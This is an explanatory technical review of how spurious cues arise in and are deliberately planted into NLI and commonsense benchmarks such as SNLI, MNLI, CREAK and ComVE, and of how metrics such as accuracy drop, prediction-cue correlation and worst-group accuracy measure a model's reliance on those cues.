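# Testing language models with planted spurious cues in commonsense and natural-language-inference benchmarks

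## What is a spurious cue, and why would anyone plant one in a benchmark?

A spurious cue is a feature of a text that correlates with the correct label in a dataset but is not a reason for that label. Suppose the writers of a dataset use the word "not" more often in false statements than in true ones. A model can then raise its score by learning that "not" goes with "false", and nobody will notice as long as the test items come from the same writers. A cue that arises from how people collected the data is called a natural cue, or an annotation artifact. A planted cue is one that an experimenter ties to a label on purpose to see how a model responds to it. Much of the research on both kinds of cue uses natural-language inference and commonsense classification tasks.

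### The tasks and their datasets

In natural-language inference (NLI), a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers, people who do small paid jobs online, saw the caption of a photo but not the photo. They wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

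*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reprints a premise and the three hypotheses a worker wrote for it. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker wrote that there are three or more people on the dock; for neutral, that the woman sells the sticks to support her family; and for contradiction, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

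According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), a second large dataset, MNLI (also written MultiNLI), came from a similar procedure, with premises from nine sources of written and spoken American English. *Investigating Self-Rationalizing Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2023) describes a third, e-SNLI, which is SNLI with crowd workers' written explanations of why each label is right.

Commonsense classification requires everyday knowledge that the input does not supply. CREAK, by Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2021), has 13,000 claims to mark true or false, such as "Harry Potter can teach classes on how to fly on a broomstick" (true). In ComVE, which Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020) describe in *SemEval-2020 Task 4*, the model must pick which of two similar statements makes no sense, for example that John put a turkey into a fridge or that he put an elephant into it. CommonsenseQA, by Talmor, Herzig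 and colleagues (2018), is multiple choice. One question asks where on a river a person could stand to watch falling water and stay dry, and the options are waterfall, bridge, valley, stream and bottom. All three datasets also have written explanations, so they are useful for testing whether explanations change what a model learns.

Researchers usually prepare a language model for such a task by fine-tuning it, which means taking a model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on labelled items. They then test it on held-out items from the same dataset. The same people's writing habits appear in both sets, so a cue that worked in training also works in the test. Out-of-distribution testing uses items on which the cue and label no longer go together as they did in training, so a model that followed the cue gives different answers from one that learned the task.

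### Labels from half the input

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little about the label. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues tested this by training a classifier that never saw the premise. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues did the same in parallel (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018). Others have since repeated the test with pretrained models: He, Zha and Wang (*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, 2019); Srikanth and Rudinger (*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, 2022); and most recently Román Jaimes (*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals*, 2025).

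| Study | Hypothesis-only classifier | SNLI accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText (words and word pairs) | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Poliak and colleagues | recurrent network | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| He and colleagues | BERT | 61.8% | 52.5% |
| Srikanth and Rudinger | RoBERTa-base | 70% | – |
| Román Jaimes | ELECTRA-Small | 61.6% | – |

Always guessing the most common label would score about 34% on SNLI and 35% on MNLI. ELECTRA-Small reached 89.4% on SNLI when given both sentences. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs did better than BERT here, which suggests that much of the leak is in the vocabulary.

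Gururangan and colleagues traced the cues in SNLI to the crowd workers' habits. Workers often negated a caption to contradict it quickly, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are cues for contradiction. To write a sentence that was certainly true, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors". To write a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause, which also made the sentence longer. Half of all SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral. The workers may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the example of a true caption, and a sentence about puppies trying to catch a stick as the example of a possibly true one.

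A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect cues that depend on both sentences, the best known of which is word overlap. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MNLI training examples whose hypothesis was made up entirely of words from the premise. Of these, 2,158 were labelled entailment and 261 were not. To test whether models had learned to predict entailment from this overlap, they built HANS, a challenge set, meaning a test set on which following a known natural cue gives wrong answers. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the overlap rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. In some of those pairs, the hypothesis reorders the premise's words ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"). In others, it repeats a run of neighbouring words ("The doctor near the actor danced", "The actor danced") or a whole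 clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", "The artist slept").

Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right when the rule gave the correct answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, most of their scores were below 10%, while chance was 50%. BERT got every pair that swaps subject and object wrong. McCoy and colleagues point to other tests in which BERT distinguished subjects from objects well, so it probably didn't fail because it lacked the grammatical knowledge.

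The results are less worrying for cues inside the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger picked SNLI items whose label a weak classifier could guess, kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI got between 76% and 90% of the rewritten items right for five of the six possible label changes. It got only 42% right for the sixth, from neutral to entailment, which doesn't fit their summary that accuracy was consistently above 70%. This doesn't undermine their main point that a strong hypothesis-only score proves that a model could ignore the premise, not that it does. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the question to more tasks and found that whether models ignore part of the input depends on the task and the data.

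### Cues in commonsense data

The equivalent test for commonsense sets is to hide the question and show only the answers. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) did this with the story cloze task, where a system reads four sentences of a story and picks the right ending from two. The dataset had been built carefully, with the same person writing both endings of each pair, and nine simple baselines had scored near chance. Yet a linear classifier that used only the style of the endings picked the right one 72.4% of the time (chance is 50%), 2.3 points below the best system of the day. Asking people to write something incoherent had changed how they wrote, so the wrong endings were slightly shorter, had fewer pronouns and used words like "hates" more often.

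COPA, short for Choice of Plausible Alternatives, asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event. For example, it asks whether a man broke his toe because he dropped a hammer on his foot or because he got a hole in his sock. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) identified superficial cues in the alternatives and reported that BERT exploited them. Balanced COPA counters these cues by adding a twin to every item, so that each alternative is right once and wrong once. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) gives an example in which "The sun was rising" explains a shadow on the grass and "The grass was cut" is wrong. In the twin, the garden looks well-groomed, and "The grass was cut" is the right answer. BERT trained on the balanced items did about as well overall as before, so it had not needed the cues it used.

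Winograd-style items depend on working out what a pronoun refers to, as in "People raise dogs because they are obedient." On one set of these items, Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model scored 49.95%, no better than always choosing the majority label. However, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) warn in their survey *Beyond Leaderboards* that a near-chance score on partial input does not prove a dataset is free of cues.

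The newer commonsense benchmarks have fewer spurious cues than SNLI, but they still have some. Onoe and colleagues tested every word in CREAK's vocabulary of about 13,000 and found 14 that correlate detectably with a label. For example, "not" and "only" correlate with false, and "and" correlates with true. A classifier using only word frequencies reached 60.3% accuracy, compared with 51.6% for always guessing the majority label. The team also wrote a small contrast set of claims in near-identical true and false versions, on which RoBERTa Large's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 61.5%. Cues can't fully explain the drop, because people also found the contrast claims somewhat harder.

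In ComVE, the two statements show no marked difference in vocabulary. But the second part of the task asks why a statement is nonsense, and in its training data negative words were about three times as common in the correct reasons as in the wrong ones. Talmor and colleagues tried to prevent this problem in CommonsenseQA by telling question writers to avoid words strongly associated with the answer and by taking most of the wrong options from concepts related to the question in the same way as the right one.

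### When is a cue spurious?

Schlegel and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it comes from the data at hand and does not bear on the underlying task. The word "not" is hard to classify under any such definition because it is sometimes real evidence. In the bamboo item, the hypothesis would no longer contradict the premise without it. But a model that reads every negation as contradiction gets some pairs wrong, such as "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats", an example from He and colleagues.

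If the hypothesis denies something the premise asserts, that is a reason for the label "contradiction". The spurious cue is the presence of a negation word in the hypothesis, which correlates with that label because of how the workers wrote. He and colleagues likewise locate the bias in a feature's relation to the label, not in the feature itself. In their notation, *b* is the suspect feature, *y* the label, *p* the training distribution and *q* the test distribution. The feature may be equally common in both, *p*(*b*) = *q*(*b*), while its relation to the label changes, *p*(*y* | *b*) ≠ *q*(*y* | *b*).

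A feature can correlate perfectly with a label without being a reason for it. Román Jaimes found that the words "nobody is" appear 1,784 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, always with the label contradiction. Those labels may all be correct, because a caption that describes somebody doing something rules out the hypothesis that nobody is doing it. But if the caption described an empty pool, the hypothesis "Nobody is in the pool" would follow from it, and the correct label would be entailment.

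In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) propose a stricter test. Let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would have been had some irrelevant factor taken the value *z*. A predictor *f* passes if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for any two values, meaning that changing the factor never changes the prediction. This works when the factor has no bearing on the answer, but it doesn't suit "not", because adding or deleting that word often should change the prediction. A more suitable requirement is that the prediction is never based on that word alone, which is much harder to measure. Veitch and colleagues accept that the analyst must judge whether a dependence is spurious, with a particular use in mind.

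### What natural cues leave open

Natural cues show that the problem is real, but they are poorly suited to experiments because their strength depends on what crowd workers happened to write. In SNLI, "nobody is" appears with the contradiction label 100% of the time and "is sleeping" 86% of the time. Researchers can't adjust these rates to find the point at which a model starts to follow the cue.

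Spurious cues can occur together in the same examples. Of the 261 MNLI pairs that go against the word-overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. As McCoy and colleagues point out, a model can handle those 133 pairs with a negation rule and still keep its word-overlap rule, so we can't tell from its behaviour on them which cue it followed.

The worst problem with a naturally occurring cue is that there is no matching model trained on the same data without it. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of a bad score the cue caused. Deleting the items that contain the cue does not solve this. Gururangan and colleagues note that if one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and so becomes a cue for those labels. McCoy and colleagues had to argue indirectly about whether the training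 data or the design of the models caused the HANS results. Researchers also have to find the cue before they can study it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that researchers often discover such flaws by hand, through chance or intuition.

Planting a cue avoids these problems. The experimenter chooses the feature, sets how closely it correlates with the label, and trains a second model on data without that correlation. Both models are still exposed to the natural cues, so a difference between them is probably due to the planted one. In an early test of this kind, He et al. added a feature to SNLI that leaked the correct label in the training data but not in the test data. With ordinary training, accuracy held up until most of the training examples contained the leak, then dropped sharply.

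A drawback of planted cues is that they are artificial. A planted cue is usually a single clean signal, often unrelated to the sentence's meaning, so a model can safely ignore it, whereas ignoring "not" would make the model misread the sentence. A training method that stops a model from following a planted marker may therefore still fail on negation, where the model has to keep using the word to interpret the sentence but stop predicting the label from its presence alone.

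## How is a spurious cue planted in a dataset?

The least intrusive way to plant a cue is to leave every text unchanged and choose which items the model trains on. *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) uses this method with CREAK, ComVE, e-SNLI and SBIC, a collection of social media posts marked as offensive or not offensive. Other researchers write the cue into the text, move the correct answer to a chosen place among the options, or put the cue in the prompt of a model that they don't fine-tune.

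### Filtering

Filtering needs a task with two labels and a cue that each item either has or lacks. e-SNLI has three labels, so Ludan and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into "not entailed". The experimenter sorts the training pool into four groups by label and by whether the cue is present. The experimenter then builds the skewed training set from equal numbers of positive items with the cue and negative items without it, leaving out the other two groups. In that set the cue predicts every label, and the text of each item is unchanged.

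Here is how the filter treats five claims from CREAK when the cue is a first verb in the present tense and the experimenter wants it to go with "true":

| Claim | Label | First verb | Cue | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most humans use both eyes together | true | use | present | keep |
| Works by the Brothers Grimm were originally written in German | true | were | absent | discard |
| Street art means graffiti which is illegal | false | means | present | discard |
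| Alan Greenspan was a comedian for a sketch show | false | was | absent | keep |
| The central organ for helping blood circulate is the kidney | false | helping | absent | keep |

The last claim is in the present tense, since its main verb is "is". But the program checks only the first verb, "helping", and records the cue as absent. So the experimenter plants whatever the program detects, which isn't always the grammatical category the cue is named after.

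Adding items back from the two discarded cells weakens the cue. Ludan and colleagues measure cue strength with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables. Let *a* be the number of positive items with the cue, *b* positive items without it, *c* negative items with it and *d* negative items without it. The coefficient is then

(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

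If *b* and *c* are both zero, the strength is 1. A set of 1,000 items with *a* = *d* = 450 and *b* = *c* = 50 has a strength of (202,500 − 2,500) / 250,000 = 0.8, and a model that used only the cue would label 90% of the items correctly. With *a* = *d* = 400 and *b* = *c* = 100, the strength is 0.6, and with 250 items in every cell it is 0. Ludan and colleagues used a strength of 1 in their main experiments and built additional e-SNLI sets with strengths of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9.

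Some papers report a cue's strength as a percentage rather than a correlation coefficient. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares training data with 10% and 90% spurious correlation. Converting such a percentage into a coefficient requires knowing what happens to the cue in the remaining items.

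Filtering discards half of the items if the cue is unrelated to the label in the original pool, and far more if the cue is rare. A word that appears in 5% of CREAK's 13,000 claims would be in only about 325 of the true ones, too few for the 500 of each label that Ludan and colleagues used.

The items left after filtering may also share features that the experimenter did not select for. In SNLI, long hypotheses are often neutral. An experimenter who ties long inputs to entailment keeps only short pairs for the "not entailed" label, and these probably include fewer neutral pairs and more contradictions than usual. The filtered dataset then has a different mix of non-entailed hypotheses as well as a length cue.

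Filtering by meaning is especially likely to select for other features along with the intended cue. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) filtered restaurant reviews so that every review mentioning ambiance had a sentiment score of 3 or 4 and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. Reviews that mention ambiance may well differ from the rest in length or the kind of restaurant they describe. The team also added a list of the concepts mentioned in the review to each prompt to make the correlation easier to learn, so the cue was planted partly by filtering and partly by insertion.

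### Insertion

The alternative is to write the cue into the text. In SNLI, He and colleagues started each hypothesis with the name of a label followed by "and", as in "contradiction and a woman is not taking money". For each training item, they used the true label with probability *p*, and otherwise a label drawn at random from all three. They did the same to the development set, which researchers use to choose settings during training, so accuracy on that set does not reveal that the model has learned the cue. In the test set, the added label was always random.

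Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, repeated the experiment on 20,000 MNLI items, with the digits 0, 1 and 2 in place of the label names. They also changed the rule so that when the marker did not match the true label, they drew it from only the two wrong labels.

The same *p* therefore means different things in the two papers. In Sanh and colleagues' design, the marker is right in a share *p* of the items. In He and colleagues' design, it is right in a share *p* + (1 − *p*)/3, because a random draw from three labels picks the true one a third of the time. The strength of a marker can be measured with Cramér's V, a relative of the correlation coefficient for variables with more than two values. When the three labels are equally common, a marker that is right in a share *s* of the items has a strength of (3*s* − 1)/2. That gives (3*p* − 1)/2 for Sanh and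 colleagues' marker and *p* for He and colleagues', so at *p* = 0.6 the strengths are 0.4 and 0.6. Both papers plot accuracy against *p*, so their curves can't be compared until one of the scales is converted.

At *p* = 1, the marker and the meaning of the sentences both predict every training label. He et al. treat this as the worst case because the data then gives a model no reason to prefer the meaning over the marker. The same is true of a filtered set with a strength of 1.

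*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) plants a cue in a toy dataset where the premise and the hypothesis are single letters, *a* or *b*, and the premise entails the hypothesis if the letters match. In training, every true item has an extra *c* after the hypothesis. No test item has the *c*, so a model that relies on it would label them all false. Random markers in the test set are more useful for diagnosis, because they still vary from one item to the next and one can see whether the predictions vary with them.

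Researchers still use insertion for much newer systems. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that could search the web or run Python code. Its training set had 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, and in one version every factual question began with the tag "[REFERENCE]". The tag was therefore associated with a tool, web search, rather than with a label. For the test, they prepared two versions of each question that differed only in whether the tag was present.

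Unlike filtering, insertion keeps every item and sets the cue's strength exactly. Any marker can be added to any sentence, so the marker isn't tied to a topic. The drawback is that the resulting text is unnatural, since nobody writes hypotheses that begin with "neutral and". A pretrained model has also already learned the meaning of "contradiction", which may make this marker easier to learn than a plural noun.

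Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tried a more natural cue. They had GPT-4o write a long passage related to a question's answer, without stating it, and put the passage before the question. Their test sets had a passage related to the correct answer, one related to a wrong answer, or none. It is debatable whether this cue is spurious. One example puts a sentence about Trump visiting China before a question about who the US president is, and a sensible reader might treat that as weak evidence.

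### Types of cue and how to detect them

Filtering works only if a program can decide whether each item has the cue. The table lists the cues that Ludan and colleagues used and the negation words that Sanh and colleagues looked for when they examined a model's mistakes.

| Type | Cue | How a program detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A negation word in the hypothesis | Compares the text with a word list |
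| Grammatical | The first verb is in the present tense, or the first noun is plural | Runs a part-of-speech tagger and reads the tag of that word |
| Length | The input is longer than the median training input | Counts characters |
| Semantic | The input falls in one of two groups of similar texts | Turns each input into a vector with Sentence-BERT, then splits the vectors into two clusters with k-means |
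| Specific to CREAK | The claim is more surprising to GPT-2 than the median claim | Computes perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text |
| Specific to e-SNLI | The premise has a word such as "woman", "girl" or "lady" | Compares the text with a word list |
| Specific to SBIC | The post mentions a username | Looks for the "@" sign |
| Specific to ComVE | The first word that differs between the two statements is a noun | Aligns the statements and tags that word |

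The types overlap, since two of the dataset-specific cues are also lexical. Word lists are the simplest detectors, but they miss any cue word that isn't on the list. For example, Sanh and colleagues' list of 15 negation words omits "nobody", which Gururangan and colleagues had linked to contradiction.

The semantic cue is the hardest for a person to notice. Nobody decides in advance what the two clusters are about, and Ludan and colleagues arbitrarily chose which one would count as "cue present". It is also the cue most likely to be related to the label, because texts with similar meanings often have the same answer.

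### Sentence pairs and answer options

An NLI item has two sentences, so the experimenter has to choose which one gets the cue. Each SNLI worker wrote one hypothesis for each label from the same caption, so features of the premise alone are almost uncorrelated with the label in the original data. One such feature is whether the premise contains a word from the list of words for women. Its correlation with the label is −0.059 in unfiltered e-SNLI data, and filtering raises it to 1. A hypothesis-only classifier would not find this cue, because it is in the premise.

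He et al. put their marker in the hypothesis because their remedy relied on a hypothesis-only classifier, and because they wanted to imitate a researcher who suspects a problem in the hypothesis but doesn't know what it is. A marker placed there competes with the natural cues in the same sentence. Those cues are strong enough that Román Jaimes argues for using hypothesis-only accuracy as the baseline for NLI, instead of the accuracy of always guessing one label.

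Some cues exist only in the relation between the two sentences. He et al. built a classifier from several of them, including the Jaccard similarity (the number of distinct words the sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two) and the difference in length divided by the total length. "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" have a Jaccard similarity of 1 and a length difference of 0, although neither sentence entails the other. An experimenter can filter examples by these measures, but inserting words to raise the overlap would usually change what the sentences mean.

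Commonsense items with answer options raise a different problem. In ComVE, the label is the position of the statement that makes more sense, first or second. The two statements are nearly identical, so a plural noun or a present-tense verb usually appears in both and doesn't favour either. Ludan and colleagues could still tie "long input" to the answer "Sentence 1", but that is an odd thing for a model to learn. Their ComVE-specific cue depends on where the statements differ, and is present when the first differing word is a noun. In one item, a woman puts on her snowsuit in the first statement and her swimsuit in the second, and then jumps into a pool. This item has the cue, but the filter discards it because the correct answer is Sentence 2, and items with the cue are kept only if the answer is Sentence 1.

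Swapping the two statements produces the same correlation without discarding the item, because the answer becomes Sentence 1 and the cue stays in place. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They arranged the options so that about 75% of the correct answers in the training data were option C, and spread the correct answers evenly over the positions in the test set. Reordering also leaves the question reading as naturally as before.

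Every one of these questions has an option C, so the cue is present or absent in each option rather than each question. If each option counts as a separate item, the correlation between being option C and being correct is (4 × 0.75 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. The method can plant only positional cues, because making the correct options longer or adding a certain word to them requires rewriting them.

### Cues in the prompt

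A model can pick up a cue without any fine-tuning. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few worked examples followed by a new question, and the examples take the place of a training set. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, chose a trigger and a target label, added the trigger to the worked examples with that label, and then added it to test items with any other label. A model that follows the trigger gets those items wrong. Their tasks were judging sentiment and spotting offensive language. The triggers were letter strings, signs, common and rare words, a neutral sentence, and a style such as Shakespearean English, which requires rewriting the whole text.

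One experiment used prompts with eight examples and varied how many carried the trigger, from one to all of those with the target label. If four examples have that label, the cue's strength, measured by the Matthews coefficient, ranges from about 0.38 to 1. Even at 0.38, the trigger never appears with the other label. A filtered set with a similar coefficient would have many items in which the cue is present and misleading, so the coefficient alone doesn't distinguish a cue that is often missing from one that is often wrong.

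In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to multiple-choice questions, including some from HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. They put a black square next to the correct answer in each worked example and next to a wrong answer in the final question.

Several of their other cues need no worked examples. The user suggests that a certain answer might be right, or the prompt includes an irrelevant fact, such as that option B begins with L, the twelfth letter of the alphabet. The prompt contains no correlation that would teach the model to follow these cues, so they test a habit the model already had. The black squares are much closer to a cue planted in a skewed training set. For every cued prompt, the team also measured how often the model chose the same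 wrong answer without the cue.

Chua and colleagues' tests used only cues that point to a wrong answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, object that such tests can't distinguish a model that ignores every cue from one that can recognise a bad cue. Their test includes cues for both correct and wrong answers, in six wordings, and places each cue before the question, just before the options, just after them or at the end of the prompt. Position matters because a model may learn to resist a cue only where the cue appeared in training.

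### Checks on the construction

Both labels should be equally common in the training and test sets. Otherwise, if the cue goes with the more frequent label, a model that has only learned to give that label can look like one that follows the cue. Ludan and colleagues balanced the labels in all their sets.

The cue should also be unrelated to the label in the test data, which has to be measured. Ludan and colleagues report the correlation for each cue in their unskewed training sets, which they sampled from the same data as the test sets. In CREAK, ComVE and e-SNLI, every value is within 0.07 of zero except the one for length in e-SNLI, which is −0.114. The correlations in SBIC are much larger, at 0.378 for the semantic clusters, −0.226 for length, and more than 0.1 for both grammatical cues. They accept all of these values except 0.378. With 1,000 items, however, chance alone rarely produces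 a correlation beyond about 0.06 in either direction, so all five of their SBIC cues fail a strict version of this check, although the username cue fails only narrowly, at −0.068. A model trained on the "unskewed" SBIC data can also learn the cluster cue, which helps it on the test set, so comparing it with a model trained on skewed data probably understates the harm that the planted cue does.

Wichers and colleagues instead reversed the correlation in the test set, so that reviews mentioning ambiance had lower scores. This makes reliance on the cue easier to see. It also means that test accuracy does not reflect accuracy on ordinary reviews and can fall below chance.

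The control model needs as many training items as the model trained on skewed data. Comparing a model trained on 1,000 filtered items with one trained on all of SNLI would confuse the effect of the cue with the effect of having less data. Ludan and colleagues trained both models on 1,000 items and tested them on 500. The cue still appears in half of the items in a skewed set, but only as often as in the original data in an unskewed set. This difference hardly matters for a cue defined by a median, but it matters for rare words. Drawing equally from all four combinations of cue and label would give a control set in which the cue is just as common but does not predict the label.

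An inserted marker can also hurt a model's performance simply because it is strange. One existing test set appends phrases such as "false is not true" to add negation words, and He and colleagues suspected it of having this problem. Tang and colleagues checked for the effect by adding the trigger only to the worked examples, and then only to the test items. In the first case accuracy changed by less than five points in all but one comparison, and in the second by less than four. These changes were far too small to explain the large drops when the trigger was in both places.

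It also helps to check that the cue is in the text. Gupta and colleagues reused prompts that Chua and colleagues had released, and replaced the instruction to reason step by step with one to answer directly. The replacement also deleted any cue that came after the old instruction. This made the cued and uncued prompts identical in 24% of the training rows, and the team had to drop those rows.

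## How is a model's reliance on a planted cue measured?

Ludan and colleagues use two measures, both calculated on the unskewed test set. The accuracy drop compares two models that differ only in their training data:

accuracy drop = accuracy after skewed training − accuracy after unskewed training.

The result is usually negative. If accuracy is 91.6% after unskewed training and 71.4% after skewed training, it has dropped by 20.2 points.

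The prediction-cue correlation is the Matthews coefficient again, but with the model's predictions in place of the correct labels. Suppose a test set has 500 items, half of them with the cue, and a model labels them as follows:

| | Predicts positive | Predicts negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Cue absent | 100 | 150 | 250 |

The correlation is (200 × 150 − 100 × 50) / √(250 × 250 × 300 × 200), or about 0.41. The model predicts "positive" for 80% of the items with the cue and 40% of those without it, a difference of 0.40. When half of the items have the cue, the correlation is close to this difference, and the two are equal if the model predicts both labels equally often.

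This calculation doesn't use the correct labels. If the labels are balanced and unrelated to the cue, the model in the table could have any accuracy from 20% to 80%. Ludan and colleagues therefore count one training method as more robust than another only if it has both the smaller drop and the lower correlation.

### How the two measures are related

Suppose a model trained on skewed data follows the cue on a randomly chosen share *q* of the test items. On the rest it does as well as the control model, which has accuracy *a* on both labels. If the test set is balanced and the cue is uninformative, following the cue gives the right answer half the time, so

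accuracy = 0.5*q* + *a*(1 − *q*).

Subtracting *a* gives an accuracy drop of −*q*(*a* − 0.5).

When the cue is present, the model predicts "positive" on the share *q* of items where it follows the cue and on half of the rest, for a total of *q* + 0.5(1 − *q*). When the cue is absent, it predicts "positive" on only 0.5(1 − *q*) of items. The difference between the two rates is *q*. Since the model predicts "positive" half the time overall, the correlation between the cue and the prediction is also *q*.

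The two measures should therefore give the same estimate of *q*. This can be checked against the published results for GPT-3 Davinci, a large OpenAI model from 2020. The figures below are averages over four cues (length, present tense, plural noun and semantic cluster), with the model trained to output only the label.

| Task | Accuracy, unskewed training | Accuracy, skewed training | *q* from the accuracies | Prediction-cue correlation |
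|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0% | 91.9% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| CREAK | 84.2% | 69.1% | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| e-SNLI | 91.6% | 71.4% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| SBIC | 79.0% | 68.4% | 0.37 | 0.37 |

For e-SNLI, *q* is (0.916 − 0.714) / (0.916 − 0.5), or 0.49, and the measured correlation is 0.494. The fit is worst for CREAK, where the model follows the cue more often than one would estimate from its accuracy, possibly because it follows the cue mainly on claims that would have been hard for it anyway, where doing so lowers its accuracy less. The SBIC row averages the results for the individual cues, and these averages differ slightly from the ones printed in the paper, 67.9% and 0.363.

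The relation does not hold if the cue is informative in the test set. When Ludan and colleagues tied usernames to the label "offensive" in SBIC, the correlation was 0.991 and accuracy fell to 42.6%. A model that always follows an uninformative cue would get 50%. Usernames must therefore have been about 15 points more common in the inoffensive test posts than in the offensive ones, which made the drop in accuracy larger.

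The correlation has a similar problem with SBIC's semantic clusters, which had a correlation of 0.378 with the label before any filtering. A model with 79% accuracy that never used the clusters would still have a prediction-cue correlation of about 0.22, because it gets most labels right. The measured value was 0.430, so perhaps half of it does not reflect use of the planted cue. Ludan and colleagues report this correlation only for models trained on skewed data, and not for the control model, which would be the natural comparison.

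### Why raw drops are not comparable

On a balanced two-label task, the drop can't be larger than *a* − 0.5 if the cue is uninformative. A model that is barely better than chance has almost nothing to lose, however closely it follows the cue. T5-base and BART-base, two much smaller models that Ludan and colleagues also tested, show how misleading this can be:

| Model and task | Accuracy, unskewed training | Accuracy drop (points) | Prediction-cue correlation |
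|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci, CREAK | 84.2% | −15.1 | 0.540 |
| T5-base, CREAK | 55.2% | −4.5 | 0.612 |
| GPT-3 Davinci, ComVE | 97.0% | −5.1 | 0.140 |
| BART-base, ComVE | 53.2% | −3.2 | 0.797 |

BART's predictions on ComVE follow the cue most of the time, but it had hardly learned the task to begin with, so it looks more robust than GPT-3 if judged only by the drop in accuracy. When BART was also trained to write explanations, its accuracy on ComVE was a point higher after skewed training than after unskewed training, yet the correlation was still 0.60. A training method that makes a model worse at the task can therefore appear to remove its reliance on cues.

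One fix is to divide the drop by the model's starting accuracy, which makes sense when guessing almost never gives the right answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) does this for mathematics problems with irrelevant numbers added. On a two-label task, however, this doesn't account for the 50% accuracy that guessing gives. T5 would lose 8% of its accuracy on CREAK and GPT-3 would lose 18%, which still ranks them in the wrong order. Dividing by *a* − 0.5 instead gives 87% for T5 and 44% for GPT-3. But T5 was only 5.2 points above chance, so a small error in either of its accuracies changes the result a lot. The correlation is therefore the better measure for weak models.

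### Reversed cues and worst groups

Reversing the cue in the test set, so that it always points to the wrong label, lowers the minimum possible accuracy. A model that follows the cue on a fraction *q* of items and has accuracy *a* on the rest then has an overall accuracy of *a*(1 − *q*). For a weak model with *a* = 0.55 and *q* = 0.6 on a two-choice task, accuracy is 52% when the cue is uninformative, a 3-point drop that is easy to miss, and 22% when the cue is reversed.

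Wichers and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each sentiment score in their reversed test on restaurant reviews, then averaged the results so that each score counted equally, however common it was.

When the cue is fully reversed in a two-label test, every mistake agrees with the cue, so an ordinary error looks the same as one caused by the cue. Only a control model can separate them. The prediction-cue correlation doesn't help, because the reversed cue is always the opposite of the label. A model that ignores the cue and is right 80% of the time still has a correlation of −0.6 with it.

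Worst-group accuracy requires no change to the test set. The experimenter divides the items into groups by label and by whether the cue is present, then reports the lowest group accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) used this measure to show that a model can be highly accurate on average and still fail consistently on atypical groups. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, describes worst-group accuracy as the most common measure of robustness to spurious correlations.

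In the simple model above, accuracy is *q* + *a*(1 − *q*) in the two groups where the cue points to the right label and *a*(1 − *q*) in the two where it points to the wrong one. For the e-SNLI averages, these formulas give about 96% and 47%, a difference that the overall accuracy of 71.4% does not show.

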